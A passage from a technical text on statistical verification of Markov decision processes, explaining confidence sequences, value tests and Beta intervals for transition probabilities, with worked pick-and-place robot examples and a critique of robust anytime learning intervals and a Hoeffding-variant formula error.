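Nature wants to move probability from good successors to bad ones, but each move increases the gambler's wealth against Q, which may not exceed 1/δ. Taking a little probability away from state r raises ln M(Q) at the rate Nᵣ/Q(r). At the minimum, no exchange between two successors can lower the expected value without breaking the limit. For this to be true of every pair, Nᵣ/Q(r) must be a linear function of V(r), so the worst distribution has the form

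Q(r) = ( Nᵣ / (η + V(r)) ) / Σ ( Nₛ / (η + V(s)) ),

where the sum runs over all successors s. The only unknown is η, which must be greater than minus the lowest value. When η is very large, Q is close to the observed frequencies. As η decreases, probability moves towards the worst successors and the wealth against Q rises steadily, so exactly one η gives M(Q) = 1/δ. A program can find it by bisection.

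For example, suppose an action leads to a dead end with value 0, a halfway state with value 0.5 and a goal with value 1. In 100 visits the robot reached them 10, 30 and 60 times. With δ = 0.05, the wealth may not exceed 20:

| η | Dead end | Halfway | Goal | Wealth against Q | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| very large | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.017 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.24 | 0.667 |
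| 0.5 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.444 | 15.8 | 0.611 |
| 0.25 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.375 | about 97,000 | 0.531 |
| 0.487 | 0.225 | 0.333 | 0.442 | 20 | 0.609 |

The wealth is still allowed at η = 0.5 but far too high at η = 0.25, so the solution lies between these values. The search ends at η ≈ 0.487, which gives a lower bound of 0.609, compared with 0.591 from three separate Beta intervals that each use a third of δ. For an upper bound, the engineer runs the same search with −V in place of V.

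The formula gives no probability to a successor that the robot has never reached, although nature may give it some. If the worst unseen successor has value V₀, the search for η must stop at −V₀. If the wealth W at that point is below 1/δ, nature multiplies the probabilities of the observed successors by (δW)^(1/n) and gives the remaining probability to that unseen successor. For example, if 100 visits all reached the goal, a dead end is possible and δ = 0.05, then W is 1/101 and the lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal is (0.05/101)^(1/100) ≈ 0.927.

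V changes at every step of value iteration and depends on the same data as C. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because whenever C contains P, the bound is correct for every V at once. The values V(r) of the states reached are numbers between 0 and 1, so the engineer could apply a betting interval to them directly, but it would be valid only for a V chosen before the data arrived, and value iteration has no such V.

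### Choosing a method

For an action with two successors, the value test gives the same result as the Beta interval, so the choice matters only when there are more. Its advantage then depends on how the values are spread. Suppose an action has 50 successors and the robot has reached each of them 20 times in 1,000 visits. With δ = 0.05 and the predictions above, the lower bounds are:

| Values of the successors | Observed average | Value test | 50 separate Beta intervals |
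| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 have value 0, 25 have value 1 | 0.50 | 0.306 | 0.138 |
| 1 has value 0, 49 have value 1 | 0.98 | 0.868 | 0.951 |

In the first row, the separate intervals allow all 25 bad probabilities to rise at once. In the second row, only one probability matters, but the value test needs more data because it also estimates the other 49. If the model's graph shows in advance that those 49 successors are equivalent, the engineer can merge them into one, which leaves a single probability to estimate.

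Kueffner and colleagues recommend the value test for most verification tasks, because samples are usually much harder to get than computing time. They suggest that a Beta mixture with suitable weights may do better if the engineer already has a good idea of the probabilities.

| Data | Suitable method | Computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two successors | Beta interval | two counts, and a bisection for each limit |
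| Several successors with varied values | value test | one count per successor, and a bisection at each Bellman update |
| Rewards or other bounded measurements | hedged betting | a grid of running products, or the whole history for each search |
| Very cheap samples | empirical Bernstein | a few running sums |

Hoeffding-type formulas, including stitching and the normal mixture, are adequate for probabilities near ½ but give unnecessarily wide intervals near 0 or 1. The Beta interval and the value test adjust automatically, because the likelihood of a candidate distribution reflects how variable its outcomes would be. This adjustment is not automatic for other bounded data. Howard and colleagues simulated measurements that were almost always −1.408 or 1 but took the value 20 once in a hundred times. A method that accounted only for the mean and the range gave intervals that were much too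 wide, while the empirical-Bernstein intervals were narrow and kept their coverage.

Speed is rarely an obstacle, since every method Kueffner and colleagues implemented handled thousands of updates per second. Numerical accuracy needs more care. Their value test was sometimes unstable, so they rounded its results in the safe direction.

The engineer must choose the method before seeing the data. Computing several confidence sequences at the full δ and reporting the narrowest can raise the error probability above δ, because each sequence may miss the true transition probability on different data. To use two methods together, the engineer can split δ between them or average the two methods' wealth against each candidate probability.

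### Why asymptotic confidence sequences are not enough

The central limit theorem gives simple intervals for almost any kind of data, and Waudby-Smith and colleagues extend this idea to continuous monitoring. Their asymptotic confidence sequence for a mean is

p̂ ± σ̂ · √( (2(nρ² + 1) / (n²ρ²)) · ln( √(nρ² + 1) / δ ) ),

where σ̂ is the observed standard deviation and ρ is a constant chosen in advance. They call such a sequence valid if some true confidence sequence exists, usually an unknown one, such that the ratio of the two margins approaches 1 as n grows. The definition sets no sample size by which the two must be close.

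The more obvious definition, which would limit the probability that any interval misses the true value after a late enough start, is useless because that probability tends to zero as the start gets later, even for a confidence sequence built with a much larger δ. The definition would therefore accept intervals that are far too narrow.

The lack of a finite-sample guarantee is a serious problem for transition probabilities. After one trial, σ̂ is zero, so the interval is the single point 0 or 1. If the true p is strictly between 0 and 1, this interval excludes it, so the probability of missing p at least once is 1 instead of δ.

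Ignoring the first m trials has the same weakness as the method of Mathis and Waudby-Smith, because a record without failures still gives the single point 1. To reduce the probability of a miss from this cause to 0.05, m must be nearly 3,000 for p = 0.999 and about 30,000 for p = 0.9999. Since p is unknown, no choice of m is safe, because for any m, a miss is almost certain if p is close enough to 1.

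Waudby-Smith and colleagues designed the method for problems where no finite-sample guarantee is available even for a single planned analysis, such as estimating the effect of a medical treatment from observational records. Finite-sample guarantees are available for transition counts, since the Beta interval and the value test keep their stated δ for every n and p.

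## Running the whole verification loop and testing it

A confidence sequence covers the next-state distribution of a single state–action pair. To verify a whole system, the engineer runs one sequence for every uncertain pair and recomputes the worst-case value as data arrive. Kueffner and colleagues describe such a loop, which has six steps for a requirement like the robot's 0.90.

### The procedure

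Before collecting any data:

1. List the states, the actions and each action's possible successors. Choose δ, the type of confidence sequence and its prior or betting rule.
2. Divide δ among the state–action pairs that have more than one successor. With an equal split over K pairs, each gets δ/K.

Then repeat:

3. Run the system from its initial state, choosing each action by any rule that uses only past observations.
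4. After each step, add the outcome to the counts for that pair. This moves the pair's own confidence sequence forward by one visit and leaves all the others unchanged.
5. Recompute the lower and upper bounds on the value of the state just left, using the worst and best distributions in the current sets. Keep the old bound if it was tighter.
6. Compare the initial state's bounds with the requirement. If the lower bound is at least 0.90, report that the system can meet it. If the upper bound is below 0.90, report that no policy can. Otherwise continue, or stop and report both bounds.

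If the true value is exactly 0.90, step 6 may never reach a decision. The engineer can still stop when the budget runs out, because the bounds are valid then too. If the lower bound ever exceeds the upper one, either a set does not contain its distribution or one of the assumptions is false.

The algorithm by Ashok and colleagues divides δ in the opposite order, first over the solving phases and then over the transitions. Every extra solving phase then needs its own share of δ. If the engineer divides δ over the pairs first, each pair's confidence sequence takes care of time, and

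Pr(for every pair and every visit count n: P(s, a) ∈ Cₙ(s, a)) ≥ 1 − δ.

This covers every combination of visit counts, so picking up can have 5,000 visits when placing has 4,800. Solving the model after every sample uses no more of δ than solving it once.

Frequent solving also helps the engineer decide where to sample next. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) describes algorithms that alternate between sampling a path and updating the bounds of the states on it. When the transition probabilities are known, these algorithms can give tight bounds on some models after building only a small fraction of the states. Kueffner and colleagues guide their sampling in the same way, by choosing the action with the highest current value in each state.

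Without one precaution, the bounds are still correct, but the upper one might never become tight. Suppose a robot can move back and forth between two shelves for as long as it likes. Both shelves' upper bounds start at 1, and each update keeps each bound at least as high as the other, so neither ever falls, even if the true value is 0.9. A group of states in which some policy can stay forever is called an end component. The usual solution is to merge the group into one state and keep only the actions that leave it.

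### Random visit counts

Because visit counts can depend on the outcomes, fixed-time intervals can fail even if the engineer checks only once, after a planned number of runs.

Strehl and Littman illustrate this with an action that returns to the same place until it happens to exit. For example, suppose a robot tries to grip a part until it succeeds, with probability ½ at each attempt. A run reaches a ninth attempt only if the first eight fail. The observed success rate after nine attempts is therefore 0 or 1/9, and the Clopper–Pearson interval for δ = 0.05 excludes ½ in both cases, so the interval is always wrong when there are nine attempts.

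In this model the overall error is still small, because a run reaches nine attempts with probability only 1/256. The error can be larger if the robot puts the part back after each success and the policy decides after every attempt whether to try again or move on. If the policy moves on as soon as the lower limit exceeds ½, the run repeats the earlier coin experiment. It then ends with a false claim within 100 attempts with probability at least 0.113, even though the engineer planned one run and computed one interval at the end.

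A confidence sequence is valid at every visit count, even when that count depends on the outcomes. An engineer who prefers a fixed-time interval can choose a number m in advance, use only the first m visits to each pair, and treat any pair with fewer visits as completely unknown.

### Why adaptive sampling is allowed

Confidence sequences assume independent draws from one distribution, but the sampler decides which pairs to visit on the basis of earlier results. Strehl and Littman show why this does no harm. Take one state–action pair and any fixed list of outcomes x₁, …, xₘ. The probability that the pair gets at least m visits and that they produce exactly this list is

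Π Pr(visit i happens, given x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) · P(xᵢ) ≤ Π P(xᵢ).

The sampler and the rest of the system affect only the first factor, which is at most 1. The second factor is the transition probability, because the next state depends only on the current state and action. So any list of outcomes is at most as likely to appear in the log as in m independent draws.

For a confidence sequence, the relevant lists are those after which the set first misses the true distribution. With independent draws, their total probability is at most the pair's share of δ, and it can't be higher in the log.

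The argument works only for upper bounds on the probability of particular lists. It does not imply, for instance, that the observed frequency is unbiased. If the robot stops at its first successful grip, the observed success rate averages ln 2 ≈ 0.69 over many runs, although the true probability is 0.5.

We can also see this result by supposing that each pair has an endless list of outcomes drawn in advance, and that each visit reads the next entry. The sampler affects how far down each list the system gets, but not what the list contains. Whether a pair's confidence sequence ever misses depends only on that pair's list, and the lists are independent. So with confidence sequences, it is still valid to multiply the pairs' confidence levels instead of adding their error probabilities, as Meggendorfer and colleagues propose, even if results at one pair determine how often the system visits another.

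Kueffner and colleagues also treat each pair separately, and for details they refer to Patrick Wienhöft's doctoral thesis, *Statistical Model Checking with Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025). The thesis develops sampling heuristics based on how people learn new tasks. A heuristic of this kind, however unusual, leaves the guarantee intact under four conditions:

- The current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, and the engineer can observe the state exactly.
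- These probabilities are the same at every visit. (A later section deals with systems that change.)
- The sampler chooses each action before anyone knows its outcome.
- The log contains every visit. If the robot's software tends to crash when it drops a part, and the last record is lost, the log contains too few failures.

### What one guarantee covers

An earlier section explained that if a learned set contains the true model, the results for all properties and policies checked on it are correct. Confidence sequences extend this joint guarantee to every set the engineer computes. An engineer who thinks of a new requirement after six months can check it against the existing data and report the result under the same δ. If the engineer later finds a better policy, the bounds for the old and new policies hold simultaneously.

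The guarantee also covers certificates, which let someone else check a result without repeating the whole calculation. For an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, a certificate is a table that gives each state s a number W(s) between 0 and 1. The checker confirms that

- W = 1 in every unsafe state, and
- in every other state, W(s) is at least as large as the highest expected W of the next state, over all actions and all distributions in the current sets.

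W(s) is then an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state from s. The proof uses value iteration, starting at 1 in the unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. These initial values are nowhere above W, and by the second condition no step can raise them above W, so their limit cannot exceed W either.

For the pick-and-place robot, dropping the part is the unsafe outcome. Suppose the current sets allow success probabilities of 0.94 or more at each step. A valid table has W = 0.06 before placing and

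0.06 · 1 + 0.94 · 0.06 = 0.1164

before picking up. The robot therefore drops the part with probability at most 0.1164. As with value iteration, it doesn't matter if the solver adjusted W to the data.

Leaving pairs out to save δ can narrow this coverage. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that, for a reachability property, the exact probabilities inside an end component don't affect the value, so the pairs inside it need no share of δ. In the example with the two shelves, the engineer could leave out the moves between them. But if someone later asks how long the robot takes to get from one shelf to the other, the engineer will have no valid interval to base an answer on. An engineer who expects new questions should give every uncertain pair a share.

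### Unknown successors

To rule out successors that have never appeared, the engineer needs either the model's graph or the lower bound p_min on all non-zero transition probabilities. Kueffner and colleagues cite arguments for using the bound in chemistry, where limits on reaction rates are often known, and for using the graph when an error rate is uncertain, because it is easier to say which errors can happen than how rare they can be.

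With p_min, the engineer can spend part of δ, perhaps half, on finding the successors. Kueffner and colleagues compute a lower limit for each successor seen so far. Once these limits add up to more than 1 − p_min, there is no room for another one. (Meggendorfer and colleagues give the threshold as p_min, which must be a slip.)

A simpler calculation often needs far less data. There are at most 1/p_min successors, and each stays unseen for n visits with probability at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. The probability that any of them is still missing after n visits is therefore at most

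(1 − p_min)ⁿ / p_min.

For p_min = 0.01 and an error probability of 0.0125, 895 visits are enough to observe every successor. This guarantee also holds at every later visit, since any successor still unseen then was also unseen at visit 895. By contrast, if an action has two equally likely successors, the lower limits from Beta intervals add up to more than 0.99 only after about 220,000 visits.

If the number of states is unknown too, the engineer can't divide δ equally among them at the start. Kueffner and colleagues suggest giving δ/2 to the first 1,000 states, δ/4 to the next 1,000, and so on. The engineer must still know every action available in the states visited. If one is overlooked, the true value could exceed the computed upper bound, although the lower bound for a known policy would still hold.

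### Mistakes that void the guarantee

- **Changing the method or prior after seeing results.** An engineer who picks a new prior after 500 trials may use it from trial 501 onwards, but must keep the wealth already computed for the first 500. Kueffner and colleagues mention another option for future work, which is to collect some samples only for choosing the prior, the method or the division of δ. These samples must then stay out of the analysis.
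- **Moving δ between pairs.** Giving a larger share to whichever pair currently holds back the result has the same effect as computing several intervals and reporting the best one.
- **Starting again with the full δ for each model version.** If each of ten versions has its own data and uses δ = 0.05, the probability that at least one result is wrong can reach 0.40. To make one promise about all the versions, the engineer has to divide δ among them.
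- **Dropping unfavourable batches.** Suppose each of the robot's steps succeeds with probability 0.94, so the task succeeds with probability 0.884 and fails its requirement. The engineer tests in batches of ten and throws out every batch with two or more failures, perhaps suspecting a badly adjusted gripper. The success rate in the remaining batches is about 0.961 per step, or 0.924 for the task. With enough data, this engineer is certain to "prove" that the robot meets the requirement. Excluding batches is safe only if the reason has nothing to do with the outcomes, such as a calibration reading taken before the batch began.

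### Testing the program

A proof applies to an algorithm on paper, and the program may do something else, as the bug in the code by Ashok and colleagues showed. Brázdil and colleagues report a related problem with an earlier version of their paper, where the appendix proved results about slightly different algorithms from the ones the paper presented. Kueffner and colleagues compared their program's results with those of a separate implementation in another programming language, and used hypothesis tests to check whether each method was correct as often as it should be.

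An engineer can test the complete loop on a simulated system with known probabilities:

1. Set the true value just below the requirement, so that every pass is false. For the robot, a success probability of 0.948 per step gives 0.8987.
2. Run the whole program on simulated data, including the sampler and the logging.
3. Stop as soon as the program reports that the system meets the requirement, or after a large fixed number of trials.
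4. Repeat with new random numbers, and compare the proportion of false passes with δ.

This test can fail to detect serious errors, because a false pass in a model with several pairs usually requires more than one unlucky estimate. The engineer should therefore also test one pair on its own with the full δ. The true probability is known in a simulation, so the engineer can stop at the first miss, which is the harshest possible stopping rule.

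Testing a method known to be wrong is also useful. A Clopper–Pearson interval recomputed after every toss of a fair coin at δ = 0.05 excludes the true probability of 0.5 at least once within 100 tosses in about 23% of simulations. If the test gives a figure near 5%, the test is faulty.

The number of repetitions determines how small an error the test can detect. Suppose the stated error probability is 5% but the real one is 7%. The engineer raises an alarm if the number of errors would have a probability below 5% in a program with a true rate of exactly 5%:

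| Repetitions | Errors expected at 5% | Errors needed for an alarm | Chance of detecting a true rate of 7% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 16% |
| 500 | 25 | 34 | 60% |
| 1,300 | 65 | 79 | 91% |

So a reliable test needs about 1,300 repetitions, and a hundred are far too few. Smaller values of δ need many more. Telling a rate of 0.14% from 0.1% with similar reliability takes about 62,000. Because δ is an input to the program, the engineer can run most of the tests at a larger value. At δ = 0.2, about 240 repetitions are enough to detect a true rate of 0.28.

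The engineer must not stop the test early because the results look good, unless the test uses an e-process. In an e-process, the engineer starts with a wealth of 1, multiplies it by 0.07/0.05 = 1.4 for every error and by 0.93/0.95 ≈ 0.979 for every correct result, and raises an alarm if it reaches 20. A program whose error rate is at most 5% has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering the alarm. If the true rate is 7%, the alarm comes after roughly 800 repetitions on average.

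Every simulation is finite, so the test can expose a faulty program, but only the proof can establish that a sound one stays correct forever.

### Wording the claim

Suppose each of the robot's steps has succeeded in 5,952 of 6,200 trials. With uniform weights and δ = 0.025 per step, the Beta intervals' lower limits are then just high enough for their product to reach 0.90. The engineer could write:

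> With error probability at most 0.05, version 3 of the robot completes the pick-and-place task with probability at least 0.90. This result uses all 6,200 trials of each step, of which 5,952 succeeded. Before the first trial, the test team chose to use one Beta confidence sequence per step, with uniform weights and δ = 0.025. The error probability covers all interim results from these trials, whatever the reason for stopping. The result assumes that each step's success probability stayed constant and did not depend on earlier outcomes. It does not apply to later versions of the robot.

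In the first sentence, the probability 0.90 describes the robot, and 0.05 describes how often the method may go wrong. The robot either meets its requirement or does not, so writing that it meets it "with probability 0.95" would be incorrect.

The word "all" in the second sentence means that the team excluded no batches. If the team had used a fixed-time interval, they would have to state in the fourth sentence that the error probability applies only to a single analysis at a sample size of 6,200, chosen in advance. If the lower bound had reached only 0.89, the team could still report it in the first sentence with the same error probability, but should add that the data so far neither prove nor refute the 0.90 requirement.

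## Robust anytime learning and Bayesian intervals

The confidence sequences in the previous section let an engineer stop at any time without exceeding the stated error probability. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Simão and colleagues, 2022) uses "anytime" to mean that a policy is available whenever the engineer stops, which does not limit how often the policy's computed value is wrong.

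### A policy ready at any moment

Suilen and colleagues want to learn an unknown MDP from a stream of observations. They assume that the engineer knows which transitions exist, and they repeat four steps:

1. Start with an interval MDP in which every uncertain transition has the interval [ε, 1 − ε]. In the experiments, ε is 0.0001.
2. Compute the policy with the best worst case, and its worst-case value.
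3. If that value is not good enough, collect more data. The exploring policy is the one that would be best if nature chose the most favourable probabilities instead of the least favourable.
4. Update the intervals and return to step 2.

Computer scientists call an algorithm "anytime" if a user can interrupt it and still get a usable answer, which usually improves the longer the algorithm runs. "Anytime-valid" refers to error probabilities, and a method can have either property without the other. A program that always outputs the best policy for the observed frequencies is anytime but gives no error probability. A verifier that uses confidence sequences but needs a week to solve the model is anytime-valid, but it is not an anytime algorithm because interrupting it halfway through the week yields no new policy.

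The difference matters because this loop can end on a favourable result. If the requirement contains a threshold, the program can compare the worst-case value with it in step 2 and stop automatically once the value is high enough. Fixed-time intervals are least reliable under this stopping rule.

*Robust and Reliable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Suilen, 2025) describes another goal of the method, which is to learn a robust MDP that can adapt when the environment changes. Intersecting successive confidence intervals permanently rules out any value that an earlier interval excluded. That is right for a fixed system, but not for one whose probabilities may change, so Suilen and colleagues wanted intervals that can move outside their earlier bounds.

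### Linearly updating intervals

Their main method adapts a 2009 proposal by the statisticians Gero Walter and Thomas Augustin. Each transition has a probability interval [L, U] and a strength interval [n₁, n₂]. The strengths state how many trials the current interval is worth, at least n₁ and at most n₂. Suppose the next batch contains N visits to a state–action pair, k of which lead to a particular successor. The new limits for that successor are

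L′ = (n · L + k) / (n + N) and U′ = (n · U + k) / (n + N).

Each is a weighted average of the old limit, with weight n, and the new frequency k/N, with weight N. The choice of n depends on whether the batch fits the old intervals:

- For the lower limits, n = n₂ if every successor's new frequency is at least its old lower limit. Otherwise there is a prior–data conflict, and n = n₁.
- For the upper limits, n = n₂ if every successor's new frequency is at most its old upper limit. Otherwise n = n₁.

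A conflict therefore gives the old interval less weight. After the update, both strengths increase by N.

Suilen and colleagues prove that if the lower limit on a transition's probability starts above zero, it stays above zero, so no choice of probabilities within the intervals can remove that transition from the model. They also prove that the updated intervals at each state–action pair still allow at least one valid probability distribution. These properties make the updated model easy to pass to a solver for interval MDPs.

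### Two updates by hand

In the experiments, every transition starts with strengths [5, 10]. Suppose the robot tries to pick up a part 20 times and succeeds 18 times. The frequency 0.9 lies inside the starting interval, which is almost [0, 1], so n = 10:

L′ = (10 · 0.0001 + 18) / 30 ≈ 0.60, U′ = (10 · 0.9999 + 18) / 30 ≈ 0.93.

The lower limit is the success rate the engineer would see after adding ten failures to the record, and the upper limit is the rate after adding ten successes. The strengths are now [25, 30].

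Suppose only 8 of the next 20 attempts succeed. The new frequency, 0.4, is below 0.60, so there is a conflict and n = 25:

L′ = (25 · 0.60 + 8) / 45 ≈ 0.51, U′ = (25 · 0.93 + 8) / 45 ≈ 0.70.

The upper limit also uses the smaller strength, because when the success rate is below its interval, the failure rate is above its interval. With two successors, the two kinds of conflict always occur together.

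The interval has moved towards the new data, as intended, but its width has fallen from 0.33 to 0.19. Without a conflict, n would have been 30 and the new width 0.20. So when an action has two successors, contradictory data make the interval slightly narrower than consistent data would. Suilen and colleagues say that a conflict may widen an interval, but under their rule this is possible only with three or more successors, because then one limit can be in conflict while the other is not.

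The extra weight that a conflict gives to new data also fades. After 1,000 trials the strengths are [1005, 1010], and the choice between them makes almost no difference. Suilen and colleagues cap the strengths to keep the method responsive to a changing system. A later section covers how well this works.

### Why the interval shrinks too fast

The figures from here to the end of this subsection are calculations from the published rule, not results that Suilen and colleagues report.

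Subtracting one limit from the other cancels k:

U′ − L′ = n · (U − L) / (n + N).

Starting from a width of about 1 and a strength of 10, the width after N trials without a conflict is

10 / (10 + N).

This width does not depend on the outcomes or the number of batches. If there are two successors and some batches conflict, the interval is even narrower. But sampling error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, so the interval eventually becomes narrower than the typical distance between the observed frequency and the true probability.

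The effect is easiest to see in numbers of successes. The interval after N trials is [k/(N + 10), (k + 10)/(N + 10)]. If the true probability is ½, this contains ½ exactly when k is within 5 of N/2. That range never grows, while the standard deviation of k is √N/2, which is 5 after 100 trials and 50 after 10,000. The table assumes that the engineer processes all the data in one batch:

| Trials | Width of the interval | Width of a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval | Probability that the interval contains ½ |
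| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.333 | 0.456 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.203 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.0099 | 0.063 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.020 | 0.09 |

At 1,000 trials, the interval contains the true value only about a quarter of the time. If the starting interval is [0.0001, 0.9999] instead of [0, 1], the figure is 0.22, because the two outermost values of k no longer count. These probabilities are for a single check at a planned sample size, so repeated checking does not explain the low coverage.

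This is because the interval measures how much the best estimate depends on the prior, rather than sampling error. A Bayesian who starts with a Beta prior of strength 10 and mean y has a posterior mean of (10y + k)/(10 + N), which covers exactly the interval above as y goes from 0 to 1. After 1,000 trials, Bayesians with these different priors would nearly agree on their best estimate, but each would still be uncertain about p. For example, someone with a uniform prior who saw 500 successes in 1,000 trials would give the interval [0.495, 0.505] a posterior probability of only 0.25.

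For a reliable system, the lower limit does better at first, because ten added failures are a large correction when real failures are rare. At p = 0.96, the lower limit exceeds the true probability in about 6% of cases after 1,000 trials and about 32% after 10,000. The proportion eventually approaches one half.

With 960 successes in 1,000 trials per step, the pick-and-place robot's lower limits are 0.9505, and their product is 0.903. The robot therefore passes its requirement of 0.90, correctly in this case, although Clopper–Pearson intervals gave only 0.891 on the same counts. A robot whose steps each succeed with probability 0.948 completes the task with probability 0.8987, just below the requirement. A single planned check passes this robot with probability about 0.02 after 1,000 trials per step and about 0.15 after 10,000. For a system this close to its requirement, more data can make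 a false pass more likely, because the safety margin shrinks faster than the noise.

### Convergence and recovery are weaker than coverage

Suilen and colleagues claim that each of these intervals converges to the true probability if the system stays the same. They also claim that the method corrects itself if an interval ever excludes the true probability, but they do not guarantee coverage.

Convergence is compatible with the table above. Both limits approach p because the observed frequency does, but the gap between them shrinks much faster than their distance from p. After a million tosses of a fair coin, the interval is 0.00001 wide and typically about 0.0005 away from ½, so it is an excellent estimate of p but almost certainly doesn't contain it.

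The claim of self-correction is true in a similar sense. A misleading early batch loses influence as data accumulate, so the interval moves closer to p. But the interval also narrows in the meantime, and at any later moment it is more likely to exclude p than before. This may be enough for an engineer who needs a good policy, since a policy often remains optimal under small errors in the probabilities. Reporting "at least 0.90 with error probability at most δ" requires coverage, however, and these intervals come with no δ.

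### The Hoeffding variant

The same paper offers a second kind of interval for users who want a guarantee. Each interval puts a margin based on Hoeffding's inequality around an estimate of a transition probability. According to a proposition in the paper, the resulting model contains the true MDP with probability at least 1 − δ. This approach has three problems.

The first is an error in the published formula. To cover a model with T transitions, the union bound divides the error probability by T, which makes every interval somewhat wider. In the version that Suilen and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, the formula divides the margin itself by T, which makes every interval much narrower:

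| | Margin after N visits |
| --- | --- |
| As published | √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ) / T |
| Corrected | √( ln(2T/δ) / (2N) ) |

The mistake is easy to overlook because the paper writes γ for the error probability and δ for the margin. One of the test models, a robot on a slippery grid, has 1,450 transitions. With an error probability of 0.01, the published margin for a transition of probability 0.55 is about 0.002 standard errors, so the interval would almost never contain the true probability. The corrected margin is about five standard errors, more than 2,000 times as wide. Suilen and colleagues acknowledged the mistake in a footnote to a revised version, which divides the error probability instead of the margin.

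Both versions centre the interval on a prior-weighted estimate instead of the observed frequency. With the prior used in the experiments, the estimate for an action with m successors is

(k + 9) / (N + 9m),

as if the engineer had already seen nine arrivals in every successor state. Hoeffding's inequality limits the distance between p and k/N, not between p and this estimate, so the proposition does not follow from it. In large samples the shift is negligible, because it shrinks like 1/N and the margin only like 1/√N. In small samples it can be decisive. Suppose an action has five successors, one of which has probability 0.95. After 45 visits, the estimate for that successor is at most (45 + 9)/(45 + 45) = 0.6, even if every visit led there. If these are the model's only transitions, the corrected margin for δ = 0.01 is 0.28, so the upper limit is at most 0.88 and the interval always misses.

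The two faults are worse together than separately. For the pick-and-place robot, with T = 4 and δ = 0.01, the published margin after 100 trials is 0.041. The interval for the probability of a successful pickup contains the true value, 0.96, only if all 100 trials succeed, which has probability 0.017.

The third problem, the reuse of δ, remains after the correction. The program computes a new model whenever the number of visits to some state–action pair or transition has doubled, and each new model uses the full δ again. Kueffner and colleagues include the paper in their 2026 list of six for this reason. Their criticism applies only to the Hoeffding variant, because the linearly updating intervals have no stated error probability to reuse. Because Hoeffding's interval is so cautious, the reuse is less serious in practice than the misplaced division and the shifted centre, either of which can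 ruin even the first check.

Kueffner and colleagues also say that the method needs a positive lower bound on every transition probability, in addition to the graph. Suilen and colleagues say that ε does not have to be smaller than the smallest true probability. They are right about the linearly updating intervals, because [ε, 1 − ε] is only a starting point and the limits can move below ε. But in the Hoeffding variant, a lower limit can never fall below ε. If a transition has probability 0.00005 and ε is 0.0001, its interval excludes the true probability however much data the engineer collects.

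David Parker co-wrote both the 2022 paper and the 2026 paper by Schnitzer and colleagues. The 2026 paper uses the correct division, and its data set is fixed, so it does not need to account for repeated updates.

### The experiments of 2022

Suilen and colleagues compared four ways of learning a model: linearly updating intervals, the Hoeffding variant, single estimates without intervals, and a modified version of the reinforcement learning algorithm UCRL2. They used six environments:

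- a chain of 30 states, where one action moves forward with probability 0.95 and otherwise returns to the start, and two others are less reliable
- a small aircraft collision-avoidance problem
- the slippery 10 × 10 grid, where the robot must avoid traps
- a choice among 99 actions with success probabilities 0.01, 0.02, …, 0.99
- a betting game of six rounds, in one version with a winning probability of 0.8 and in another with 0.2.

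Suilen and colleagues ran each experiment 100 times, with up to a million simulated runs of the system, and measured performance and estimation error. Performance is how well the computed policy does on the true MDP. Estimation error is the policy's worst-case value on the learned model minus its true value. A positive error means that the worst-case value overstates how well the policy does, which they regard as unacceptable.

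Linearly updating intervals were the first to find an optimal policy in every environment, although the Hoeffding variant did about equally well on the chain and the grid. On the chain, both methods chose wrong actions after about five runs, probably because of a few misleading outcomes, and recovered after about 100. UCRL2 made a similar mistake later and needed 100,000 runs to recover. In the unfavourable betting game, caution is the right strategy from the beginning, so a robust policy is optimal even before any learning. Only the method without intervals played badly, and it took almost 10,000 runs to recover.

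Suilen and colleagues attribute UCRL2's slowness to its broader exploration, but its wide intervals probably contribute too. The modified version keeps UCRL2's original margin, which accounts for elapsed time and has large constants. On the 30-state chain, after 100,000 steps, an action needs about 7,500 visits before that margin falls below 1. Of the three interval methods, only UCRL2 used a margin that accounted for repeated updating, but this came with by far the widest intervals.

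The single estimates were often too optimistic. The three interval methods were "conservative in general", with some exceptions in the full results. The linearly updating intervals had the best estimation errors overall.

These results support the claim that the method finds good policies quickly, but they are weak evidence about coverage. In the chain, for example, the actions move forward with probabilities of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05, so even rough estimates rank them correctly. The estimation error is more relevant to verification, but averaging it over many repetitions can hide frequent errors. For an action tested N times, the average lower limit is about pN/(N + 10), which is always below p. The average estimation error is then negative at every sample size, even when the lower limit is above p in nearly half of the runs, so a test of coverage would have to count those runs.

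If the program used the published formula, with its misplaced division, the Hoeffding variant's intervals in these experiments were far narrower than a valid method's, and its results provide little evidence of how a valid version would perform.

### Do Bayesians need to correct for optional stopping?

Many Bayesians would object to adjusting a result for the number of checks. In 1963 the psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman and the statistician Leonard Savage argued that the rule for ending data collection is irrelevant to interpreting the data. Their argument rests on the likelihood principle, according to which all the evidence that data provide about p is in the likelihood, the probability of the data as a function of p.

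In a standard example, two engineers each observe nine successes and three failures. One planned to run 12 trials, and the other planned to stop at the third failure. The likelihood is proportional to p⁹(1 − p)³ in both cases, so a given prior leads to the same posterior. But a classical test of p = ½ against higher values gives the first engineer a p-value of 0.073 and the second 0.033. The p-values differ only because the engineers would have acted differently if the data had been different. Supporters of the likelihood principle consider this a defect of both p-values and coverage, because both depend on data that nobody saw.

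The Bayesian position also has a mathematical justification. Let x be a record of n trials with k successes. The probability of stopping with exactly this record is

pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ · (1 if the rule stops at x, otherwise 0).

The second factor does not contain p, so it cancels in the posterior. Suppose p really is drawn from the prior, as when robots come from a factory whose quality distribution the engineer knows. Then, among all robots for which testing ends with record x, the proportion with p in any given range equals the posterior probability of that range. This property, called calibration, holds for every record and therefore for every stopping rule. In *Optional stopping: No problem for Bayesians* (2014), the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder demonstrated it with simulations and recommended optional stopping in practice.

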